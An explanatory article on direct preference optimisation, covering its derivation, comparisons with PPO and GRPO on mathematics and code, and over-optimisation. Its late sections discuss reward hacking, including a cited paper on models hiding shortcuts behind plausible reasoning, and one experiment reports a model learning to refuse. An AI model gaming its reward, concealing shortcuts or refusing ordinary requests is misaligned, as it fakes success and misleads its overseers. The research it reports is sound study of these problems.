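# Where Direct Preference Optimisation Fails: Reasoning Tasks and Over-optimisation of the Implicit Reward

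## How DPO turns a language model into its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, so that the model shifts towards answers like the better ones. Developers usually apply it late in training, once the model can follow instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a second network to score answers, then train the language model by trial and error to score well. DPO uses neither a second network nor trial and error.

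Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found two problems with DPO. On mathematics and code, training with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs improves a model less than reinforcement learning on newly generated answers, and sometimes leaves it worse than before training. DPO also over-optimises, meaning that past some point the model's answers get worse while the training loss still improves. Both problems are puzzling because the 2023 DPO paper contains a proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Explaining them starts with how that proof works and what it assumes.

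### From preference pairs to a reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After a first, general phase of training on text, developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

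SFT requires someone to write a good answer. It is often easier to say which of two answers is better, so RLHF uses comparisons. In the standard pipeline, the SFT model generates two answers to a prompt and a person picks one. The chosen and rejected answers form a preference pair. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 conversations with an assistant, each ending in such a pair.

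A pair records which answer won but not by how much. To get from wins to a score, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

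Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. DPO relies on the fact that these probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

To estimate the rewards, developers train an explicit reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. They minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. Then they train the language model on the RLHF objective:

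maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over answers that the model samples during training. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the trained model shifts probability onto answers that are rare under the reference. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward scores mean little, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

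### The derivation

On paper the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The optimal model, π_opt, gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β, which equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π_opt.

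Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.8 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.28. The optimal model therefore gives the better answer 65% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference model. With β = 1, it would give that answer only 23% of the time.

For a real language model nobody can add up Z(x), because the sum runs over every text the model could write. RLHF therefore looks for the optimum by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

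r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

In the two-answer example, the first term is 0.118 for the better answer and −0.082 for the worse one. Each value is 0.082 below the true reward because it leaves out β log Z(x). This omitted term is the same for both answers, so the two values differ by 0.2, as the true rewards do.

Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that two language models can compute. Put the model in training in the place of π_opt, fit it to the pairs just as one would fit a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

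loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) ).

The implicit reward is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It serves the same purpose as the explicit reward model's score in RLHF, and anyone can compute it from the trained model and its reference. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer.

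With β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 experiments, the loss starts at −log σ(0) = 0.693, because the two models are identical before the first update and both logarithms are zero. If training then makes the chosen answer twice as likely as under the reference and the rejected answer half as likely, the implicit rewards become 0.069 and −0.069, the margin is about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. This is a small drop for a fourfold change in the odds. Reducing the loss on this pair to 0.1 requires a margin of 2.25, or a change in the odds by a factor of about six billion. In long texts, small changes to each token can add up to this. With two answers of 300 tokens each, it is enough to raise the probability of every token in the chosen answer by roughly 4% and lower that of every token in the rejected answer by the same amount.

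Each gradient update combines a step that raises the log probability of the chosen answer with a step that lowers that of the rejected one, and scales both by σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). This weight starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.465 in the example above. It approaches zero for pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and one for pairs that it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

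Other methods keep the margin m and change only the function applied to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) groups them with DPO as direct alignment algorithms. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (m − 1)², which is lowest at m = 1, and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which is flat beyond m = 1. The DPO loss keeps falling as m grows, but ever more slowly.

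### Reinforcement learning and automatic checks

The last stage of RLHF usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between sampling from the current model and making several passes of updates over those samples. For each action, which in a language model is a token, it estimates an advantage, or how much better the result was than expected. The expected result comes from a value function, which for a language model is typically another large network trained alongside it. Updates make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes from a single batch. Once an action's probability has moved more than about 20% in the favoured direction since sampling,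 moving it further no longer improves the objective. On seven robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a normalised scale, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping only limits change relative to the model that generated the samples, so RLHF also applies a KL penalty at each token to keep the model close to the reference model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematical problems, where the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer and an accurate value for each token is hard to learn. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem, 64 in the paper's main run. In the basic version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the answer gets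 that advantage. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 16 of the 64 are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss.

Shao and colleagues still took their rewards from a trained reward model. Mathematics and code often allow a simpler method called a verifiable reward, where a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against test cases. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a checker that accepts 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. They excluded proof problems, which such a checker can't easily grade, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly without sound reasoning.

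A verifiable reward can also label preference pairs for DPO, so using one does not require reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, then picked a correct one at random as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. They skipped problems where the answers were all correct or all incorrect, since no pair could be formed. GRPO gets no reward signal from these problems either, because every advantage is zero.

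### "Direct" and "offline" are separate properties

Standard DPO is offline, which means it trains on answers and labels that are fixed before training starts. PPO and GRPO are online. They train on on-policy data, which are answers generated by the current model or a very recent version of it.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range between offline and online training with a single number, s. One copy of the model generates answers while another trains, and the generating copy receives the current weights after every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when s is infinite. Their semi-online runs used values of 5, 10 and 100. Many papers use the term "iterative DPO" for semi-online training in a few long rounds, where the model trains on the whole dataset, then generates new answers that are labelled and used in the next round. Longer intervals use hardware more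 efficiently because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for the next update.

DPO fits anywhere on this range because its loss can be applied to answers from any source, including another model. The original method was both direct and offline, but these are separate properties. A method is direct if it trains the language model on preference pairs rather than training it to maximise a reward model's score. It is offline if the answers are fixed in advance.

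Online DPO is direct but not offline, and it needs a judge during training because newly generated answers can't have been labelled beforehand. Lanchantin and colleagues used the checker for mathematics. For open-ended requests, they used a reward model and took its highest-scoring answer as chosen and its lowest-scoring answer as rejected. This reintroduces a reward model, but only to rank answers, and its scores never enter the DPO loss. A method can also be offline without using the DPO loss. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, which Shao and colleagues ran as a baseline, the SFT model generates answers once, a correctness check filters them, and the model learns to imitate those that pass.

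| Method | Where the answers come from | What judges them | What the update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed set | People, a reward model or a checker, before training | Which answer of a pair is better |
| Online DPO | The current model, at every step | A reward model or a checker, during training | Which answer of a pair is better |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The SFT model, once | A checker | Correct answers only, by imitation |
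| PPO in RLHF | The current model | An explicit reward model | The score, compared with a learned expectation |
| GRPO | The current model, in groups | A reward model or a checker | The score, compared with the group's average |

Comparing offline DPO with PPO or GRPO therefore changes both the loss and the data, and often the judge as well, so we can't tell from a gap in performance which change caused it.

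### The claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". They proved that any reward function can be converted to exactly one reward of the form β log(π / π_ref) by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, which does not change the preferences it predicts. A reward written as this log ratio can therefore express any pattern of preferences that an explicit reward model could, and the model that minimises the DPO loss is the one RLHF would reach with a reward fitted to the same preference pairs.

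The experiments in the same paper covered film-review sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, but not mathematics or code, and used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries were chosen over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In the sentiment task, where the experimenters knew the true reward, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on that true reward. If the two methods share an optimum, the gap must come from how close each one gets to it.

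The equivalence needs four premises, which hold only partly in practice:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards. However much better one answer is, the worse one must keep some chance of winning the comparison.
- The data cover the answers that a model could give. The proof asks for a reference model that gives every answer a probability above zero, and the pairs have to range widely enough to pin down the rewards. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey, state one strict version. Take the ratio between an answer's probability under some model and its probability under the process that produced the data, and average it over that model's answers. For every possible model the result must stay below a fixed bound.
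- The model class can express the optimum. The derivation searches over all probability distributions, as if one could set the probability of each answer separately, whereas a neural network computes all of them from shared weights.
- Training minimises the loss exactly. PPO pays its KL penalty on newly sampled answers throughout training. The DPO loss has no such term, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that its KL constraint holds only at the optimum and not on the way there.

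## What direct comparisons found on mathematics and code

The claim that DPO fails at reasoning can mean either of two things. It can mean that DPO makes a model worse, so that a model that solved 50% of a set of problems before training might solve only 45% afterwards. It can also mean that DPO improves the model less than an online method such as PPO or GRPO would, for example from 50% to 55% rather than to 60%. To show degradation, researchers need only the scores from before and after training. To show a smaller gain, they also need an online run from the same starting model. Degradation is a reason not to use DPO at all, but a developer might accept a smaller gain from a method that costs much less to run.

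### Competitive programming with Code Llama

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reported results that appear to support both claims. They used Code Llama, Meta's family of code models, at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and two sets of programming contest problems, APPS and the harder CodeContests. APPS has introductory, interview and competition levels. Both sets include test cases, so PPO needed no reward model. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

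DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For APPS, Xu and colleagues had the model write five programs for each training problem and used the tests to separate the correct programs from the incorrect ones. When all five failed, as happened on many problems, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. They call this iterative DPO. For CodeContests, they also ran offline DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

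They scored APPS by pass@5, the share of problems that a model solves when it may write five programs for each. If 10% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, it has a 41% chance of solving that problem in five attempts. For CodeContests they used 10@1k, which resembles a contest with a limit on submissions. The model writes 1,000 programs, the public tests in the problem statement filter out most of the bad ones, and only ten are run on the hidden tests.

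| Benchmark | Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, pass@5 | 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| | 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| | 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS interview, pass@5 | 7B | 7.8% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| | 13B | 8.7% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| | 34B | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| APPS competition, pass@5 | 7B | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| | 13B | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
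| | 34B | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests test set, 10@1k | 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO scored below both the SFT model and PPO in every row. At 13B, its losses relative to the SFT model were under one point at every level, which is too small to mean much, and Xu and colleagues gave no error bars. Other losses were large. SFT had raised the 34B model's introductory score by 5.8 points over prompting Code Llama with a few worked examples, and iterative DPO lost 4.4 of those points.

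Offline DPO did far worse on CodeContests, where its score fell from a starting point of 15.2% to 0.0%. After one pass through the data, the model was producing what Xu and colleagues describe as "many meaningless code snippets". PPO scored 22.4%, beating the previous best result of 16.4% from AlphaCode, a larger model. But PPO's advantage over SFT depended on model size. At 7B, PPO ended slightly below the SFT model at all three levels of APPS.

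### How even the contest was

PPO needed a good deal of tuning to get there. Xu and colleagues' first version, with a batch size of 64, scored 18.0% on introductory problems with the 34B model. That is less than half the SFT model's 38.6%, and well below iterative DPO. They then made three changes:

- They normalised the advantages, which keeps the size of updates steadier from batch to batch. The score rose to 38.1%, still just short of SFT.
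- They enlarged the batches, which brought it to 42.3%.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the trained model, as a moving average of its weights, so that the KL penalty no longer tied training to the SFT model. This gave the final 44.4%.

Untuned PPO also lowered the share of CodeContests problems solved within 1,000 attempts, from 12.0% to 7.7%. DPO is therefore not the only method that can make a model worse at code, and the claim that it brings a smaller gain than PPO holds here only when PPO is carefully tuned. The untuned results alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning ruins code models and that DPO is the safer choice.

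Xu and colleagues also tuned DPO, though less than PPO. They tried several batch sizes, and with the 13B model they tried three values of β. DPO's average score on APPS was between 12.0% and 12.6%, while PPO's was between 14.1% and 15.1% at the same three values. A badly chosen β does not seem to explain the gap.

The two methods also received unequal amounts of training. PPO made 16 passes over the problems, generating and testing new programs each time, and Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. DPO made only one pass. Stopping there was sensible, since that pass had made the model worse and a longer run would probably not have reversed the decline. But PPO learned from many more tested programs than DPO did, and no run gave DPO as many.

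The origin of the pairs is a bigger problem. All five of the 34B SFT model's programs fail on 61% of introductory and 90% of interview-level test problems. If its failure rate on the training problems was close to that, most of the chosen answers for APPS were solutions from the dataset, while the rejected answers were the model's own. Such pairs differ in style as well as correctness, so a model can reduce the DPO loss by learning the difference in style. In the offline CodeContests run, the model had written neither answer.

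One of Xu and colleagues' checks suggests that this mismatch matters a lot. DPO averaged 12.8% on APPS with the 13B SFT model as the reference, but 0.24% with the pretrained Code Llama, whose own answers are less like those in the pairs. The same change lowered PPO's average only from 15.1% to 13.8%. They attribute DPO's weakness to narrow coverage in the preference data, and prove that the DPO loss can be at its minimum for models that PPO would never produce. Their code results show that DPO can badly damage a model when the pairs are far from what it would write, but can't show how DPO would have performed on pairs made entirely from the model's own programs.

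The same team found no such collapse on conversation, where DPO improved on the SFT model, though by less than PPO did. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons about helpful and harmless assistants, and scored the answers with a reward model not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Human judges preferred PPO's answers to DPO's 45% of the time, preferred DPO's 29% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

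In their safety experiments, DPO raised a Llama 2 model's share of safe answers from 41.6% to only 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%. DPO reached 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the preference data. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, raised this to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%. However, the safer DPO models were not very helpful. The iterative version scored 2.96 points below a published baseline model on helpfulness, whereas PPO scored 1.69 above it. When they ran PPO on data without either kind of pair, the model's helpfulness fell to 8.04 points below the baseline because it had learned to refuse.

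### The same starting model and the same pairs

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one source of unfairness by training PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used. They also took PPO's prompts from the same dataset as the pairs. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets, none limited to mathematics or code.

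Averaged over the five datasets, PPO came out ahead by 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. Across all their benchmarks its lead was 0.7 points, small but statistically significant. The reasoning score combines BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, with GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The coding score comes from two sets of short programming tasks. The averages hide a good deal of variation:

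| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Most of PPO's lead on reasoning comes from a single dataset, Nectar. Without it, PPO's average lead shrinks from 1.3 points to about 0.3. On coding, PPO beat DPO with all five datasets and always finished above the SFT model, while DPO finished below the SFT model with three. The evidence therefore supports both claims for coding, but only weakly supports either for reasoning.

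Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO alone on a wider range of 14 datasets. It lowered the coding score with seven of them and the reasoning score with six. The choice of training pairs made more difference than the choice between DPO and PPO. UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated on several qualities, gave the best reasoning score. A set of only 6,949 pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions also raised the reasoning score, by 1.9 points.

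Ivison and colleagues noticed that after PPO their models were far more likely to write out intermediate steps on a mathematics problem, even when the prompt contained no example of this. They suggest that this may explain PPO's advantage, but they did not test it separately.

PPO also has a reward model, which developers can improve without collecting new answers. The SFT model scored 46.0% on GSM8K. PPO with a 13B reward model raised this to 53.0%, and a 70B reward model trained on the same pairs raised it to 58.0%. When Ivison and colleagues also took the prompts from GSM8K's training problems, the score reached 62%. The larger reward model helped little on other tasks, and the average over all their benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training it on a broader mix of preference data didn't help either, as the GSM8K score then reached only 51.5%. Some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement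 learning on mathematics therefore comes from a better reward model, which standard DPO doesn't use once the pairs are labelled.

Their runs on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, show that PPO can degrade performance too. The SFT model scored 58.6 on reasoning. DPO lowered this to 56.2 and PPO with an 8B reward model lowered it to 57.0, while PPO with a 70B reward model raised it to 60.8. Adding extra mathematics and code prompts to the 70B setup should have helped, but the score fell to 40.6. On coding, DPO and all three PPO runs scored below the SFT model.

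PPO's modest gains required much more training time. Training the 13B model with DPO on about 60,000 pairs took nine hours on Google's TPU chips. PPO took three days, after roughly ten hours to train the reward model.

### GSM8K after training on chat preferences

The most widespread evidence of degradation comes from models that were not trained on mathematical preference pairs. In *SimPO*, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared models trained with different preference losses on general chat data, then tested their other abilities. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log probability per token. They tuned each method separately. Their "base" settings used preference pairs from an existing dataset, while their "instruct" settings used pairs of answers generated by the model they were about to train.

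| GSM8K accuracy (%) | SFT | DPO | IPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 22.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

DPO lowered the score in all four settings, by 0.2 to 18.9 points. The largest drop came in a setting where the model had generated its own preference pairs, so using a model's own answers does not by itself prevent a drop if the training is about something other than what is being tested.

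The damage was also narrow. The Llama 3 instruct model that lost 18.9 points on GSM8K after DPO lost only 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It gained 7.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and it also did better in chat comparisons.

CPO and ORPO, the two methods in the table that mostly held up, both add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. On the Llama 3 instruct model, these two and two other methods with such a term, RRHF and SLiC, scored between 64.6% and 67.4%, while the five methods without one scored between 43.9% and 58.2%. But RRHF fell to 4.8% on the Mistral base model, and every method lost a little on the Mistral instruct model. Meng and colleagues think the imitation term is probably why ORPO kept its score, and they point to earlier work in which adding one to DPO prevented the loss on mathematics.

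Meng and colleagues also suggest more ordinary explanations for the drop, including the choice of training data, the hyperparameters, and a mismatch between the chat format used in training and the plain format of the test. A format mismatch could lower a model's GSM8K score without reducing its ability to do arithmetic. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a 3B model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the expected format exactly and 62.9% when the scorer accepted other formats. Meng and colleagues did not report how much of their drop would remain under more lenient scoring.

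They ran no online reinforcement learning, so their results are evidence about degradation but not about how DPO's gain compares with PPO's. Other evidence suggests that a model trained with PPO on chat preferences could also have degraded. When Ivison and colleagues continued their best PPO run beyond one pass through the prompts, GSM8K accuracy began to fall, while the model kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. Part of the loss on mathematics probably comes from optimising for a judge's preferences in conversation, whichever algorithm is used.

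### Newer models

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs that each model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. This is close to the best case for offline DPO, because the pairs match both the model and the test. DPO improved the starting model at every size:

- from 19.6% to 34.0% at 0.5B
- from 31.2% to 49.1% at 1.5B
- from 10.7% to 14.4% at 3B, under the strict format rule
- from 75.8% to 83.9% at 7B

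At 1.5B, a form of GRPO reached 58.0%, 8.9 points more than DPO. DPO still improved the model, but by less. At 0.5B, GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly less than DPO, and Li did not run it at the two larger sizes. Imitating the reference solutions also beat DPO at 1.5B, with 54.4%, so online training was not the only way to do better. Two other variants of GRPO did worse than DPO at 1.5B, and one dropped the model to 5.2%.

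The lead also did not carry over to harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, five of the 1.5B models, including the DPO and GRPO ones, scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters most where the format of the answer affects the score. If so, part of the 8.9 points could reflect better formatting rather than better arithmetic. The study is a single-author preprint, and it would be useful to repeat the comparison with larger models.

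Lanchantin and colleagues had a similar result with an 8B Llama model. Offline DPO improved its performance on mathematics, but by less than semi-online DPO, online DPO or GRPO did.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, a 2026 paper, reports a case where neither claim holds. The starting model already solved 94.0% of GSM8K. It solved 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO, but only 87.6% after SFT, which trains by imitation. The comparison is not quite fair to SFT, because DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth as many training examples, so it had less opportunity to change the model. The high starting score also left little room for improvement, which makes it hard to tell which method teaches more. On 30 problems from AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition, the starting model solved five, the DPO model four and the GRPO model six, but these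 differences are too small to rank them.

Of the two claims, the one that DPO produces a smaller gain than online methods has held up better. The gap appears with tuned PPO on Code Llama, on coding with all five of Ivison and colleagues' datasets, and with GRPO on some of the newer models. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the online method usually trained on more judged answers and sometimes used a better judge.

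How much DPO degrades performance depends heavily on the training data. Performance fell most when models were trained on programs they had not written, or on chat preferences with little connection to the mathematics in the test. When Li and Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on the models' own right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, offline DPO improved them. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues ran the equivalent test on code, with pairs made only from a model's own right and wrong programs. Most of their results also come from Code Llama and Tülu 2, which are now old models.

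## Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Most of the comparisons on mathematics and code used only one score from before training and one from after. Over-optimisation makes a model improve for a while and then get worse, and researchers can see this only by scoring the model at many points during training. They first did this for RLHF, where the reward model is a separate network and they could plot its score alongside the true quality of the answers.

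### A proxy reward and a gold one

Human judgements at so many points would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They defined this "gold" model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

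As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. More preference data and larger proxies gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and only made it level off sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

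Noise in the proxy score can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, choosing answers with a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, only by less than expected. Researchers usually give two other explanations. One is that training moves the language model towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and the reward model scores some of these far too high. The other is that the reward model may have learned to reward something that merely correlates with quality in the preference data, such as length.

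### What DPO could be over-optimising

The proxy in that experiment stays frozen while the language model trains against it, so over-optimisation has a clear meaning. DPO has no frozen proxy, because its implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), depends on the model being trained and changes with every update.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, gives

π_ref · (π / π_ref) / Z = π, with Z = 1.

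Every DPO checkpoint, including the SFT model before the first update, is the model that maximises its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. The average implicit reward of a model's own answers is β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so the reward and the penalty in the RLHF objective always cancel. Measured by its own implicit reward, a DPO model therefore can't be under-optimised or over-optimised.

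The set of preference pairs stays fixed during DPO training, so the proxy that DPO over-optimises is the loss on those pairs. Researchers check whether the answers get worse within a single run and across finished runs with different values of β, and they use the KL divergence to measure how far each model has moved from the reference model.

Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it sees repeatedly. In their 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms, Rafailov and colleagues often saw quality fall during the first pass through the data, when the model had seen each pair at most once.

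Whether to call this reward hacking is less clear. In the usual definition, which *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) takes from earlier work, a model trained to maximise a proxy reward learns to exploit loopholes in it instead of doing the task. (The same paper uses "implicit reward hacking" for something unrelated to DPO's implicit reward, namely a model hiding a shortcut behind plausible reasoning.)

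*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument for calling this over-optimisation. The trained model is the optimum for its implicit reward, so any exploitation in its behaviour must come from that reward. The arithmetic above adds some support. The average implicit reward of the model's own answers rises with the KL divergence, so if a judge likes those answers less and less, the reward rises while the judge's rating falls, as Gao and colleagues found.

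Rafailov and colleagues, however, consider reward hacking "not well-defined" for direct alignment algorithms. DPO neither trains a separate reward model nor samples new answers that could expose errors in its implicit reward. The rise in average implicit reward is also weak evidence of over-optimisation, because preference pairs determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so its levels at different checkpoints aren't comparable. In RLHF, one can tell a badly learned reward from one that was optimised too hard by replacing the reward model and running PPO again, but DPO learns and optimises the reward in the same step, so the two faults look alike.

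Rafailov and colleagues describe how an offline method might exploit errors about answers it never sampled. They interpret the model's raw score for each possible next token as an estimate of the reward still to come if the answer continues that way. Each estimate depends on the estimates for all the tokens that could follow, and the preference pairs contain very few of those. An error about an unseen token can therefore spread back to tokens in the pairs. When β is small, each estimate depends almost entirely on the following token with the highest estimate, which is often an overestimate. This is a theoretical interpretation, and other mechanisms could produce the same decline.

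"Over-optimisation" is the safer general term because it describes the decline without implying a cause. "Reward hacking" fits when researchers can identify a feature that raises the implicit reward without improving the answer.

### The rise and fall in DPO's win rates

The main evidence that DPO over-optimises comes from the same 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. They used about 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit post summaries and Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each, for 63 combinations in total. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

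Runs with a smaller β moved further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. With all three losses, the win rates of the summaries first rose and then fell as this divergence grew. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so differences between neighbouring points mean little. The evidence for over-optimisation is that the same rise and fall appears across losses and model sizes.

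The hump also appeared within single runs. At loose KL budgets, meaning small values of β, most runs did best within the first 25% of the data, then declined as the KL divergence rose. One pass took about 720 updates, so these runs peaked within about the first 180, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150 of those. The timing is approximate because each run had only a few checkpoints, but such an early peak leaves developers little time to notice that a run is going wrong.

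Smaller models did worse. The 1B models reached much higher KL divergences at the same settings and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9B models were less prone to decline. In DPO one network serves as both language model and reward model, so a larger network might help because it learns a better reward, as larger proxy reward models did in RLHF. The DPO runs can't separate the effects of the two roles, so they may not conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that the size of the language model hardly changed the point at which performance peaked.

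IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9B it showed little or no over-optimisation. Its loss pushes a pair's margin back down once it passes 1, whereas the DPO loss sets no limit on the margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 is still a large change, because it means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

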